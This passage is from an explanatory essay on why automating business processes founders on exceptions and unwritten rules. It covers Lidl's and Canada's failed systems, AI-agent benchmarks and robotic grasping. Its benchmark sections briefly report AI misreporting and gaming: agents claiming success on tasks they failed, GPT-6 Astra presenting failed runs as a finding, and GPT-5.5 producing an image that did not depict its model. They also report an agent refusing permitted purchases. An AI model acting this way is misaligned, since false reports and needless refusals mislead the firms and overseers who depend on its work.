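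If better tools cut the cost of automating a variant from £4,000 to £200, the rare variants become worth automating too, and the share of automated orders rises to 98%. Rules written for this year's 400 one-off variants won't help with next year's, which will be different. The firm will still get about eight strange orders a week and need somebody who can handle them. That person will also find it harder to stay familiar with the business when software handles all the ordinary orders.

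Sinofsky (2024), a former Microsoft executive, writes in *Automating Processes with Software is HARD* that the biggest lesson from decades of attempts at automation is that the hard part is handling exceptions, not the usual flow of work. Sinofsky adds that people tend to judge a process from the outside, where it looks slow and repetitive, and rarely think their own work would be so easy to automate.

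### Three older remedies

Firms have tried for decades to reduce variation or work around it. The most ambitious method is to run the whole firm on one enterprise resource planning (ERP) package. The package's designers must assume a normal way of doing each job. A firm that works differently can change its practice, which means retraining staff and perhaps upsetting customers. Or it can pay programmers to change the package, and check those changes whenever the supplier releases a new version. If a package allows one discount per customer, for example, the wholesaler must either simplify the contractor's prices or maintain its own pricing code for as long as it keeps the package.

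Standardising one part of a workflow can also create new exceptions elsewhere. *The Machines Are Not So Easy to Ride* (Simons, 2019) gives the example of motorway tolls. Replacing the person in the booth took more than a payment machine and some sensors, because some drivers don't pay. To deal with them, operators added cameras that read number plates and connections to police databases. Simons reports that the video booths were more expensive than staffed booths.

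Shared data formats are a remedy for differences between firms. With electronic data interchange, a customer's computer sends an order in a standard form that the supplier's computer can process without anyone retyping it. This works well for large, steady flows of similar orders. But a format can specify where the quantity goes but not the unit, and many fields are optional, so trading partners still have to agree on how to use them. A large customer may insist on its own version, and the heating contractor will still leave orders by voicemail.

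Robotic process automation (RPA) automates work without removing the differences between firms. A script copies a worker's clicks and typing in the existing programs, so the firm doesn't have to replace its old order system or persuade anyone to change. In *Burned by the bots*, Edlich and Sohoni describe a mining company whose finance department saved 30 working days a year by automating its journal entries and another 60 by automating its monthly reports. Other firms had more trouble expanding from a few scripts to thousands. A script that fetches an employee's salary may fail when the employee goes on maternity leave and another system takes over. Program screens also change, and a small change to an application form can undo months of work on a script that was nearly ready.

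Edlich and Sohoni, of the consultancy McKinsey, found that several firms had suspended their RPA programmes. They drew on conversations with dozens of executives, so they can't show how common such failures were, but their explanation fits the long tail of variants. They also point out that a firm may do better to delete unnecessary fields from a form than to have a script copy them.

### Lidl's abandoned stock system

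Lidl, a German discount supermarket chain, started to replace its old stock system in 2011, according to the trade publication Computable. The new system, eLWIS, used a standard package for retailers from the German software company SAP, which presented eLWIS as a central system that would harmonise Lidl's older ones. By late 2016 Lidl had about 10,000 stores and more than 140 distribution centres. Bdaily's *Lidl rolls out SAP for Retail with KPS* (2016) reported that Lidl had tried eLWIS in Austria and planned to introduce it in its other countries over the next couple of years. In April 2017 SAP gave Lidl an award as one of its best customers.

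The known difficulty was how to value stock. Suppose a store has 1,000 jars of jam that Lidl bought for €1 each and sells for €1.50. The stock is worth €1,000 at purchase prices and €1,500 at retail prices. If the store cuts the price to €1.20, the retail value falls to €1,200 while the purchase value stays the same. Any program that uses the value of stock to calculate losses from theft or profits has to be set up for the method that applies.

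Lidl used purchase prices, whereas SAP's package used retail prices. *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it* explains that Lidl feared losing a competitive advantage if it switched, so programmers adapted the software. RetailDetail, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that costs rose, efficiency fell and at one point several hundred consultants were working on the project. In July 2018, after spending about €500 million, Lidl abandoned the SAP-based system, eLWIS, and decided to develop its old system further. *Lidl ceases major project Elwis* (Schmnidtgen, 2018) quotes a statement that the cost-benefit analysis clearly favoured this decision.

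These accounts are short and mostly second-hand. They don't show how much of the €500 million went on the valuation problem. Lidl's head of IT had left in May 2017, so management may have contributed too. The accounts also don't show whether using purchase prices gave Lidl an advantage or was just what its managers were used to, which Lidl could have found out much more cheaply in 2011 than in 2018.

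### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government decided to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that the new system, Phoenix, had to handle over 80,000 pay rules, which came from more than 105 collective agreements with unions and from other employment contracts. Phoenix also had to take data from 34 separate personnel systems. The government bought a standard package, PeopleSoft, and added more than 200 custom programs. Testing each rule for just 15 minutes would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's work, and still wouldn't cover combinations, such as an employee who goes on parental leave while temporarily doing a manager's job.

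The old system had handled these rules because about 2,000 pay advisers did much of the work by hand. The change removed about 1,200 of these advisers from 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Each new adviser therefore had to do the work of 2.6 old ones, which Phoenix was supposed to make possible by automating manual steps.

The budget for building and introducing the Phoenix pay software was 155 million Canadian dollars. When the main contractor, IBM, estimated the cost at $274 million in 2012, the executives in charge cut the project to fit the budget. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), they removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay and automatic calculation of some pay for temporary promotions. They also cancelled the only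 pilot, because the software had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

Phoenix went live in two waves in February and April 2016. A year later, about 51% of employees had an error in one fortnightly payment. By June 2017 the pay centre had 494,500 outstanding requests, five times as many as just before the launch. New collective agreements had raised pay retroactively, and advisers had to process almost 40% of these increases by hand.

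The variation only partly explains the failure. The Auditor General called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight", and a competent manager would not have launched it in that state. But the number of rules made the project expensive, and the executives saved money by cutting functions that handled the awkward cases. The Government of Canada (2026) has since acknowledged that the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, underestimated how hard it would be to work with more than 30 personnel systems that each sent data differently.

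The loss of experienced staff made recovery harder. PIPSC (2026), a union that represents many federal employees and so has an interest in the matter, argues that the expertise needed to fix Phoenix had gone by the time it began to fail. It puts the cost of dealing with the failures since 2017 at nearly $5 billion, about 70 times the $70 million the government had hoped to save each year.

### The replacement for Phoenix in 2026

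The government is preparing to replace Phoenix and more than 30 personnel systems with a commercial product called Dayforce. An independent review of Phoenix in 2018 concluded that the government should have simplified its pay rules first. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found that progress on simplifying them had been slow. The government and the unions simplified retroactive pay in 2018. In 2022 officials identified four more areas to simplify, including temporary promotions and payment for unused leave. By September 2025 they had presented the unions with a proposal on only one of these and had reached no further agreement.

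A simpler rule leaves some employees better off and others worse off, so the two sides have to negotiate it, and better programming does little to speed up the negotiations. Rather than wait, the department asked for three additions to Dayforce that would handle the existing rules, costing almost $4 million a year. By May 2026 it planned nine, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). That is far fewer than the hundreds of customisations in Phoenix, and the department says the supplier will maintain them as part of its normal service.

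The government has made more progress with procedures that it can change without the unions. The department identified 250 personnel and pay processes to standardise, such as transfers between departments and job offer letters, for which each department had its own templates. It had finished designs for 191 of them by September 2025. But no department has to use the new procedures until it moves to Dayforce, so nobody yet knows how well they will work.

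People still do most of the pay centre's work. Between 26 February and 25 March 2026, it processed 79,000 transactions by hand and 25,000 automatically. Another 206,000 were waiting, 92,000 of them for more than a year. The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, but the Auditor General found that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or temporary-promotion pay during the 2024–25 financial year. The two figures measure different things, since an employee receives many payments in a year. About two-thirds of the errors the auditors examined came from wrong data entry and the rest from delays, so the quality of the information departments send matters as much as the pay software.

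Tests with real employee data began in June 2026, and the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* sets a 2027 target for moving the first three organisations. The goal is to move all organisations by March 2031, 15 years after the launch of Phoenix. A preliminary estimate puts the cost at $4.2 billion, excluding the departments' own switching costs. In January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule to shorten the time it would run two pay systems. The Auditor General warned that this would leave less time for testing and for clearing old errors before they pass into Dayforce.

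### What a firm may lose by standardising

Canada's pay rules are expensive to automate, but many exist because employees bargained for them. The wholesaler's odd practices are also useful, because the packer's and the driver's habits prevent scratched taps and lost deliveries. If every wholesaler adopted the standard practices built into the same software package, the contractor would have little reason other than price to choose one wholesaler over another.

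Suppose 30 long-standing customers order by voicemail, and each brings the wholesaler £10,000 a year in gross profit. Making them all use an online form with exact item numbers would save £35,000 a year in clerks' time. The firm would still gain £5,000 a year if three of them left, but it would lose £5,000 a year if four did. An event log can show how often clerks have to interpret a voicemail, but not which customers would leave if they couldn't order that way. The firm could find out by asking them, or by trying the form with a few customers first.

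A new company would inherit no variations in procedure and could try to avoid creating any by offering one price list, one order form and one kind of delivery. This might suit many buyers of plumbing parts. But the first large hospital to offer it a contract may insist on using its own order numbers, and the company will then have to decide whether the contract is worth adding a second procedure.

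## How AI agents cope with unwritten and varied practices

A new clerk at the plumbing wholesaler could learn about the hospital's order numbers in a morning, either from a colleague or by finding out why the hospital rejected an invoice. Nobody would have to write, test and maintain a software rule. If an AI agent could learn the job in a similar way, by reading old messages, asking questions and using the programs already on the clerk's computer, a firm could automate its work without standardising it first.

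This would also let the wholesaler pay about the same for every order, however unusual, instead of spending £4,000 on each process variant. Suppose an agent handles an unusual order for £1 and saves £5 of a clerk's time, and a mistake costs £40 to fix. The firm gains as long as the agent gets fewer than one in ten of these orders wrong.

### Using the clerk's screen

The most direct way to give an agent access to old software is to let it use the same screen as the clerk. The wholesaler's 20-year-old order system would then need no changes. A program sends a screenshot to the AI model, which replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text. The program carries out the action and repeats the cycle with a new screenshot. An RPA script may fail when a button moves, but an agent looks for the button on the screen.

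This works well for short tasks. On desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists success rates of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best system in August.

Longer tasks are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 workflows that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and recover missing employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the claim halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a simulated user.

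In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows but earned 54.8% of the available marks. It rarely had trouble clicking or typing. The agents in the test forgot conditions they had been given, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. A workflow takes around 300 steps, so even one uncorrected mistake per thousand steps would spoil about a quarter of attempts.

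Scores have risen since then. Steel.dev lists a 41.7% full completion rate for Claude Fable 5.1, though part of the improvement may come from Anthropic's changes to some of the tasks and the grading. An agent from Simular, which helped create the test, completed 28.25% at a cost of $15.70 per task.

Guessing is the most worrying of these behaviors for the wholesaler. When the heating contractor orders "the usual fittings", an agent that guesses can send plausible but wrong fittings to the building site, and nobody will notice for days.

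### Connecting through a common protocol

An agent can avoid the screen if the firm's systems have interfaces for other programs. The best-known common standard for connecting agents to them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. A programmer writes a small program, called a server, that sits in front of an existing system such as the stock database.
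2. The server offers a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and the form of the input it needs. A tool for checking stock might need an item number.
3. The agent's software fetches this list and gives it to the AI model together with the task.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the input.
5. The server runs the request and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action.

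Like any shared interface, the protocol reduces the number of connectors needed, from 100 to 25 for a firm with five agent products and 20 systems. It can also carry screen actions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used an MCP server that offered clicking, typing and dragging as tools, and also let its agent run commands directly on the same computer. The wholesaler could likewise use direct connections for its newer programs and the screen for the old order system.

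But MCP standardises only the form of a request. A stock tool that returns "46" complies with the protocol even if the shelf holds 34 valves, and the protocol doesn't specify who gets a discount.

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business programs, tests how well agents find such information. According to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task simulates a small company with customer records, spreadsheets and an inbox, and gives the agent one request. The agent has to work out which of about 500 operations across 47 programs it needs.

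In one task, a salesperson has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent must mark it as won and notify the right team. Three customers have almost the same name. The spreadsheets contain both old and current exchange rates and customer categories. The rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't identify. That rule also requires a second notice if the customer has an urgent complaint open, and the complaint is filed under the customer's parent company. A program checks the final records and emails, and one error fails the whole task.

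| Department | Best score, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 68% |
| Operations | 68% |
| Finance | 65% |
| Sales | 59% |
| Support | 46% |
| Human resources | 43% |

These scores average 58%, but they come from several models, each the best in its department. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% across all departments and Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Progress has been fast, as the best models scored below 10% when the test first came out, but it would have to continue for some time before the wholesaler could accept the error rate.

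Most of the failures were also hard to notice. In an analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that agents reported success on 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed, depending on the model. A clerk who is stuck usually tells someone, which is how a firm learns that a case is unusual.

Agents in AutomationBench can't ask questions, so every rule they need is written down somewhere. The benchmark is therefore a good test of searching, but it doesn't test whether agents can discover unwritten rules, such as an agreement made by telephone.

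### A shared store of the firm's rules

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all of a firm's agents share a single store of its rules. An agent would then not have to search the inbox for the same rule every morning. If the firm instead wrote its rules into each agent's instructions, a change in the discount policy would mean updating the order, invoice and complaints agents separately. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, the part of SAP that sells software for managing business processes.

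Software first divides the firm's policies and procedures into "process atoms", each containing a single rule. Each atom records the rule's name, its source, when it applies, the required action and the reason for it. Tags link it to a department, a process or a type of document. Another program looks for duplicates and conflicts, such as a general policy that accepts price differences of up to €250 on an invoice and a local one with a lower limit. A human expert then approves, edits or rejects each change. When an agent starts a task, it describes the situation and receives only the atoms that apply.

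Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this with an agent that handles employees' purchase requests at an invented company. Nine documents contained 11 purchasing rules among other material. The agent received each of ten requests four times and had to either create a correct order or refuse.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
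| Passages similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| The shared store of rules | 88% | 95% |

The second method failed when a rule applied to every request. The finance policy required every purchase to have a cost centre, a code for the department that pays. A request for notebooks didn't resemble the passage containing this rule, so the search missed the passage and the agent ordered the notebooks without a code. Most of the store's remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, because the software had recorded one rule too broadly.

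Ten requests are too few to tell 88% from 95% with any confidence, and both models are old. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also left out the simplest alternative, giving the agent all nine documents, which they consider unrealistic for a large company. It may be realistic for the wholesaler, because GPT-6 Astra can take in about a million tokens (word fragments), or several thousand pages, at once. The store's more lasting advantages are probably that people can see which rules the agents follow and that a correction reaches every agent at once.

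Its main limitation is that somebody has to supply the rules. Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue that organisations already have most of the knowledge but need to put it into a usable form. Bandara, Gore and colleagues, who have built agent systems for several organisations, disagree. In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026), they write that informal rules and exceptions rarely appear in documents, so agents that work in ideal cases fail in real ones.

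In *Beyond Copy-and-Paste*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed 20 people at video game studios. Managers' attempts to automate workflows that involved several people stalled because someone had to extract the unwritten rules, and some employees were reluctant to help. Individuals who used AI for tasks closely related to their own work did better. One product manager had an AI write database queries and kept adding what it needed to know to a shared document. Over several months, the share of queries that failed fell from 70–80% to 5%. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a firm can build its store of unwritten rules gradually from corrections, without writing everything down in advance. The firm would have to accept failed queries for several months, but these do less harm than failed deliveries.

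### Completing whole pieces of work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and professionals spent an average of about 25 hours on each. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

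The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Yanakiev (2026) found that this was still the top score on 7 September. The agents could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model and depict a redesigned bathroom. It made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't show the model.

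The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge in place of the human ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of the projects the AI accepted deserved to pass. A firm without people couldn't yet trust such a judge to check its work. A critic agent was more useful during the work, when it reviewed drafts and sent them back for improvement.

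Freelance projects come with a written brief, so they involve little of a firm's unwritten practice. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't show that AI can automate a profession. AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, includes more workplace context, with the relevant facts spread over thousands of chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 met all the criteria in only 3% of the test's tasks. The stronger models handled the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

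Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI on its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, but a person would have had to correct or redo every task. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

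Epoch had already removed basic chart production from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents will probably take over much office work in the same way, changing little while they meet 65% of the criteria and then being handed the work quickly once they meet nearly all of them.

More intelligence may not be enough to close the gap. The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. That is one writer's judgement, though it fits the results at Epoch. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as a test in which agents use real software for professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on this test by 5.2 points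 for less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Finding out where AI is useful

A firm that knows where to use AI can gain a lot from it, even if the AI falls well short of these standards. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, call the search for these uses the "mapping problem". They ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month online training programme. All the firms had the same AI tools, technical training and credits to pay for the tools, according to McAulay's *Harvard INSEAD AI Training Experiment*. Half were also shown how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

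The firms that saw these examples found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for staff was the same.

The researchers chose the groups at random, so the information probably caused these differences. However, the largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of firms. If nine startups each had revenue of $10,000 and one had $100,000, raising only the largest firm's revenue to $271,000 would make the total 1.9 times as high. The real gains may have been spread more widely, but a typical firm shouldn't expect to double its revenue.

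The experiment is encouraging for established firms in one respect, because examples of other firms' work are easy to share and can spread quickly. But a startup can try a new way of working the next day, while the wholesaler has to consider customers who expect their old prices and staff who may think they are training their replacements. The startups also found most of their new uses in product development and strategy, whereas much of the wholesaler's work is processing orders. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear overall effect from an earlier experiment that gave some owners of ordinary small businesses in Kenya advice from GPT-4, though that model is now very old.

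### Firms built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. Both groups came from the startup programme Y Combinator and from American firms that received their first venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a level flatter. Investors valued the two groups about equally.

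So if an ordinary startup had 40 employees, 16 of them engineers, a similar AI-native firm would have about 30 employees, 14 of them engineers. That is a real reduction, but still far from a firm without people. The comparison may overstate AI's effect, because founders who build around AI may differ from others in skill or ambition, and a high valuation can reflect excitement about AI as well as what the firm produces. It may also understate the effect. Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* notes that the data predate the latest tools, so newer firms may be even smaller.

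Kim and Koning find that these startups save labour mainly by building AI into what they sell, rather than by adding AI tools to existing workflows. For example, a company that sells automated legal research doesn't need a lawyer for each new customer. The wholesaler can't save labour this way, because it sells valves rather than work that AI can do.

Ahmed's interviews are consistent with these comparisons. Only three of the 20 game studios had organised themselves entirely around AI, and all three had done so from the start. One had just five technical employees. These studios kept their designs and procedures in plain text files that both people and AI could read, and they took about four weeks instead of four months to make a playable sample of a game. The studios supplied these figures themselves, and interviews with so few studios can't show how many similar ones have failed.

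### Redesigning large firms

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) presents a survey of 501 managers and executives at American organisations that were at least testing agents. Only 16% said that their business processes were prepared for agents, and 5% that they were highly prepared. Even among organisations that already used agents on a large scale, the figure was 46%. Interviewees blamed poorly documented processes, inconsistent data and established habits.

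Most of these firms add agents to their existing processes, which Deloitte calls "layering". A software architect at a healthcare company said that redesign was too expensive because projects had to show a return within three to six months. Yet 31% of respondents expected their organisation to rebuild at least half of its processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four.

Deloitte sells advice on this kind of redesign, so it benefits if managers believe they are unprepared. The survey collected opinions and didn't inspect any processes. Because it left out organisations that hadn't tried agents, it may overstate how ready American firms are. The four-year forecasts are best read as intentions.

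Barclays, a British bank, has described a redesign of the checks it makes before accepting a business customer. It has to establish who owns the company and whether there is a risk of financial crime, which can take months because many teams work one after another and often collect evidence by hand. Computer Weekly's *Why business process reinvention is needed for agentic AI workflows* (2026) reports that the bank has developed one agent to gather data from several sources, another to work out which policies apply and a third to carry out the procedures. Barclays presented the project at a conference held by Camunda, its software supplier, and gave no figures for time saved or errors.

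In Barclays' design, conventional software with fixed rules controls the order of the steps and the handovers between teams, and the agents work inside those steps. Barclays therefore still needs a standard process at the top level, but it can leave much of the variation between customers to the agents. This is a compromise between the old approach of writing a rule for every variant and using an agent that learns everything as a new employee would. It may remain the best option for a bank even when agents become much more reliable, because a bank has to prove to regulators that it carried out every check.

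### Whether new firms can avoid the redesign

If redesigning old firms is slow, new ones might take their customers. A new plumbing supplier could sell online, keep all its rules in one place from the start and employ very few people. An old wholesaler that lost its customers to this supplier would close without having reformed its procedures.

This could happen quickly where customers can switch easily and the product is digital. But the new supplier would still have to follow many rules and practices set by the organisations around it. The hospital will require its own order numbers. Manufacturers have their own catalogues and delivery days, and may demand payment in advance from a firm with no credit history. The supplier's fittings must meet the same drinking-water regulations as everyone else's. Its bank has to carry out checks like those at Barclays before opening an account. Better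 agents can fill in the forms, but the other organisations still decide how long their own steps take.

Winning customers also takes time. Ahmed concludes that AI has made games much easier to produce, but that the resulting number of games has made it harder to find an audience. A plumbing supplier would also need time to win customers, because contractors care whether the right valves arrive on time and can judge that only from a record of past deliveries.

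The new supplier would probably attract the simplest customers first. A plumber who pays the list price and orders online has good reason to try a cheaper shop. The heating contractor has less reason to switch, because he already gets a discount and someone at the wholesaler understands his voicemails. As the simple customers leave, the old firm has to spread the cost of its warehouse and vans over fewer and more complicated orders. It may go bankrupt, or raise its prices and survive by specializing in complicated customers. In the second case, the unwritten practices last longer than they would have without the competitor.

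Some organisations can't realistically be replaced by competitors. No startup can compete with the Canadian government to pay its civil servants, so the government has to either reform its pay rules or automate them as they are.

### What an agent could learn about the telephone discount

The wholesaler's order system has nowhere to record the heating contractor's discount, but clerks have typed the agreed prices onto invoices for years, and the accounts department has kept copies. An agent could compare the invoiced prices with the price lists of the time and might find the following.

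| Pattern in five years of invoices | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| 58 purchases of ten or more valves, all at 15% below list price | A standing discount |
| Two purchases of fewer than ten valves, both at list price | A minimum quantity, or two mistakes by a clerk |
| Fittings at 10% below list price until March 2024, and 8% since | A new agreement, or a clerk who remembered the wrong figure |
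| One boiler at 25% below list price | An apology for a late delivery, a clearance sale or a typing error |

Monday's order is for forty valves. All the plausible explanations give a discount of 15%, so the agent can price the valves without asking anyone. At a list price of £20 each, they cost £680 instead of £800. For the fittings, the agent should ask the sales director whether 8% is correct. The order can go ahead in the meantime, because the goods don't leave until Thursday and the invoice comes later, which gives the director three days to answer. The questions about small orders and boilers can wait until the contractor places a small order or buys a boiler.

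Specific questions also help the director remember, as the puzzling invoice helped the clerk in Suchman's accounting office. The director is more likely to recall a deal when an agent points to a price change in March 2024. If 300 customers had special prices and the agent asked two questions about each, at three minutes per answer, the director would spend 30 hours answering them, which is a nuisance but no reason for a delay of years.

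Some promises don't appear in the invoices. For example, the director may have offered the contractor a bonus for spending £50,000 in a year, but the contractor has never spent that much. An agent would have to ask generally whether there were any other agreements, and the director might forget this one. If the director has left the firm, the contractor may be the only person who knows about the offer, and would benefit from remembering it as more generous than it was.

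Once the agent has inferred a rule, somebody must decide whether the firm will follow it. A clerk can confirm what usually happens but normally has no authority to commit the firm to a price. The sales director can confirm what was promised and approve an ordinary discount, but the owners may want to approve any discount that leaves little profit. The agent shouldn't approve its own rule by default, because it could turn an old typing error into permanent policy or be deceived by a customer who leaves a voicemail falsely claiming a "usual 30%" discount.

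In the kind of store that Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose, the approved rule might look like this:

- **Name:** Valve discount for the heating contractor.
- **Source:** 58 past invoices, and the sales director's confirmation on 7 December 2026.
- **Applies to:** Orders of ten or more valves.
- **Action:** Charge 15% below the current list price.
- **Purpose:** The contractor agreed to buy all the valves for its school projects from the wholesaler.

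The purpose is worth recording because it shows when the rule should end. If the contractor starts buying its school valves elsewhere, an agent can notice this in the sales records and ask whether the discount still applies.

A firm without human workers would need its owners to delegate these approvals in advance. They might let an agent adopt any discount that at least 20 invoices support, provided the sale still earns a gross margin of 12%, and otherwise charge the last price paid. The firm would then sometimes honour a clerk's old mistake, but that may cost less than keeping a director to check. It would also have to record every promise. If the sales director agrees a price by telephone, the store will be out of date unless the director reports the deal or an agent listens to the call.

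## Why handling objects is hard for robots

Five of the twelve steps in the wholesaler's workflow require handling objects, so an agent that has worked out the heating contractor's discount still can't pack the order. Suppose the contractor's "usual fittings" include brass elbow joints, which the warehouse keeps loose in a bin with tees, straight connectors and elbows of other sizes. A new employee could pick one out and drop it into a bag without any training. A robot has to see the elbow, choose a grasp, make contact, notice and correct any slipping, and let go, and each of these actions can fail in a different way.

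### Picking up one brass elbow

A camera records colours, and a depth sensor or a second camera adds distances. The software uses both to estimate where each fitting lies and which way it points. Shiny brass makes this harder, because reflections shift as the camera moves and can spoil the distance readings. Fittings also cover each other, and a half-hidden 22 mm elbow may look like a 15 mm one. Picking the wrong size is the worst mistake in the job, because the contractor gets the wrong part even if every later step goes perfectly.

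Next, the software has to choose where to place the fingers, how far apart to open them and from which direction to approach. It usually generates many possible grasps, rejects those in which the gripper would hit the bin, and ranks the rest by how firmly they are likely to hold. The chip company NVIDIA trained a model called GraspGen-X on billions of simulated grasps so that it could do this for any gripper. A grasp that looks good can still fail if the hidden end of the elbow is stuck under a tee.

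The arm then moves in and the fingers close. The robot measures the angles of its own joints very precisely, but it has only the camera's estimate of where the elbow is. If that estimate is 3 mm off, one finger touches first and pushes the elbow, which may roll away. The motor current rises when the fingers meet resistance, which shows that they have touched something, but not what or where.

To lift the elbow, the fingers must squeeze hard enough for friction to carry its weight. With one finger on each side, each must press with a force of at least

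F = W / (2μ)

where W is the weight and μ (mu) is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 100-gram elbow weighs about 1 newton. If μ is 0.3, each finger has to press with 1.7 newtons, but a film of oil that lowers μ to 0.1 raises this to 5. A camera can't measure μ, so robots usually squeeze harder than necessary. This does no harm to brass, but it can mark a chrome tap or crush a cardboard box.

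If the grip is too weak, the elbow begins to slide. Fingertip sensors could detect the tiny vibrations this causes, but many grippers have none. Without them, the robot can detect the slip only when the fingers close further than they should or the camera shows the elbow in the wrong place. If there is time, the robot can tighten its grip or put the elbow down and start again. An elbow that comes completely loose falls 5 cm in a tenth of a second and 44 cm in three-tenths.

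Even letting go of an object can be hard for a robot. When it places a pipe elbow in a thin plastic bag, the bag can cling to the robot's fingers, fold over its own opening or catch the elbow on its edge. The robot therefore has to look again to check that the elbow is inside.

If each of the six steps works 99% of the time, the robot fails with about one elbow in 17. But a dropped elbow, unlike an invoice with the wrong price, is easy to notice, and trying again takes only a few seconds.

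### Why contact is hard to simulate

The force on a robot's finger can rise suddenly when it touches the elbow. Suppose the finger moves at 10 cm per second and the software sends 50 commands a second, so the finger travels 2 mm between commands. If the metal fingertip and the brass elbow together give way by 1 mm for every 50 newtons, an unexpected contact can raise the force from zero to 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg sack, before the next command arrives. Motor controllers can react faster and cap the force, but someone has to choose a suitable cap. A rubber pad that gives way by 1 mm per newton would keep the force to 2 newtons, but the elbow could then tilt in the grip.

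A simulator has to get all of this right for robots to learn from it. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, explains that the forces depend on very small deformations and microscopic variations in the surfaces, which are extremely difficult to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation works much better for drones and robot dogs, even when they do backflips. This is probably partly because a robot dog touches the ground with only four feet and can correct a bad step with the next one, while an elbow fitting in a full bin may touch five others, which all move when it does.

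Writing a better simulator is mostly programming and physics, so AI that is good at both might remove some of this difficulty before robots become more skilful. Someone would still have to measure how brass, rubber and plastic behave.

### Skin and fingers

People correct a slipping grip without thinking, largely because they can feel the object slip. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long to light one, using her eyes and what she could still feel in the rest of her hand and her muscles.

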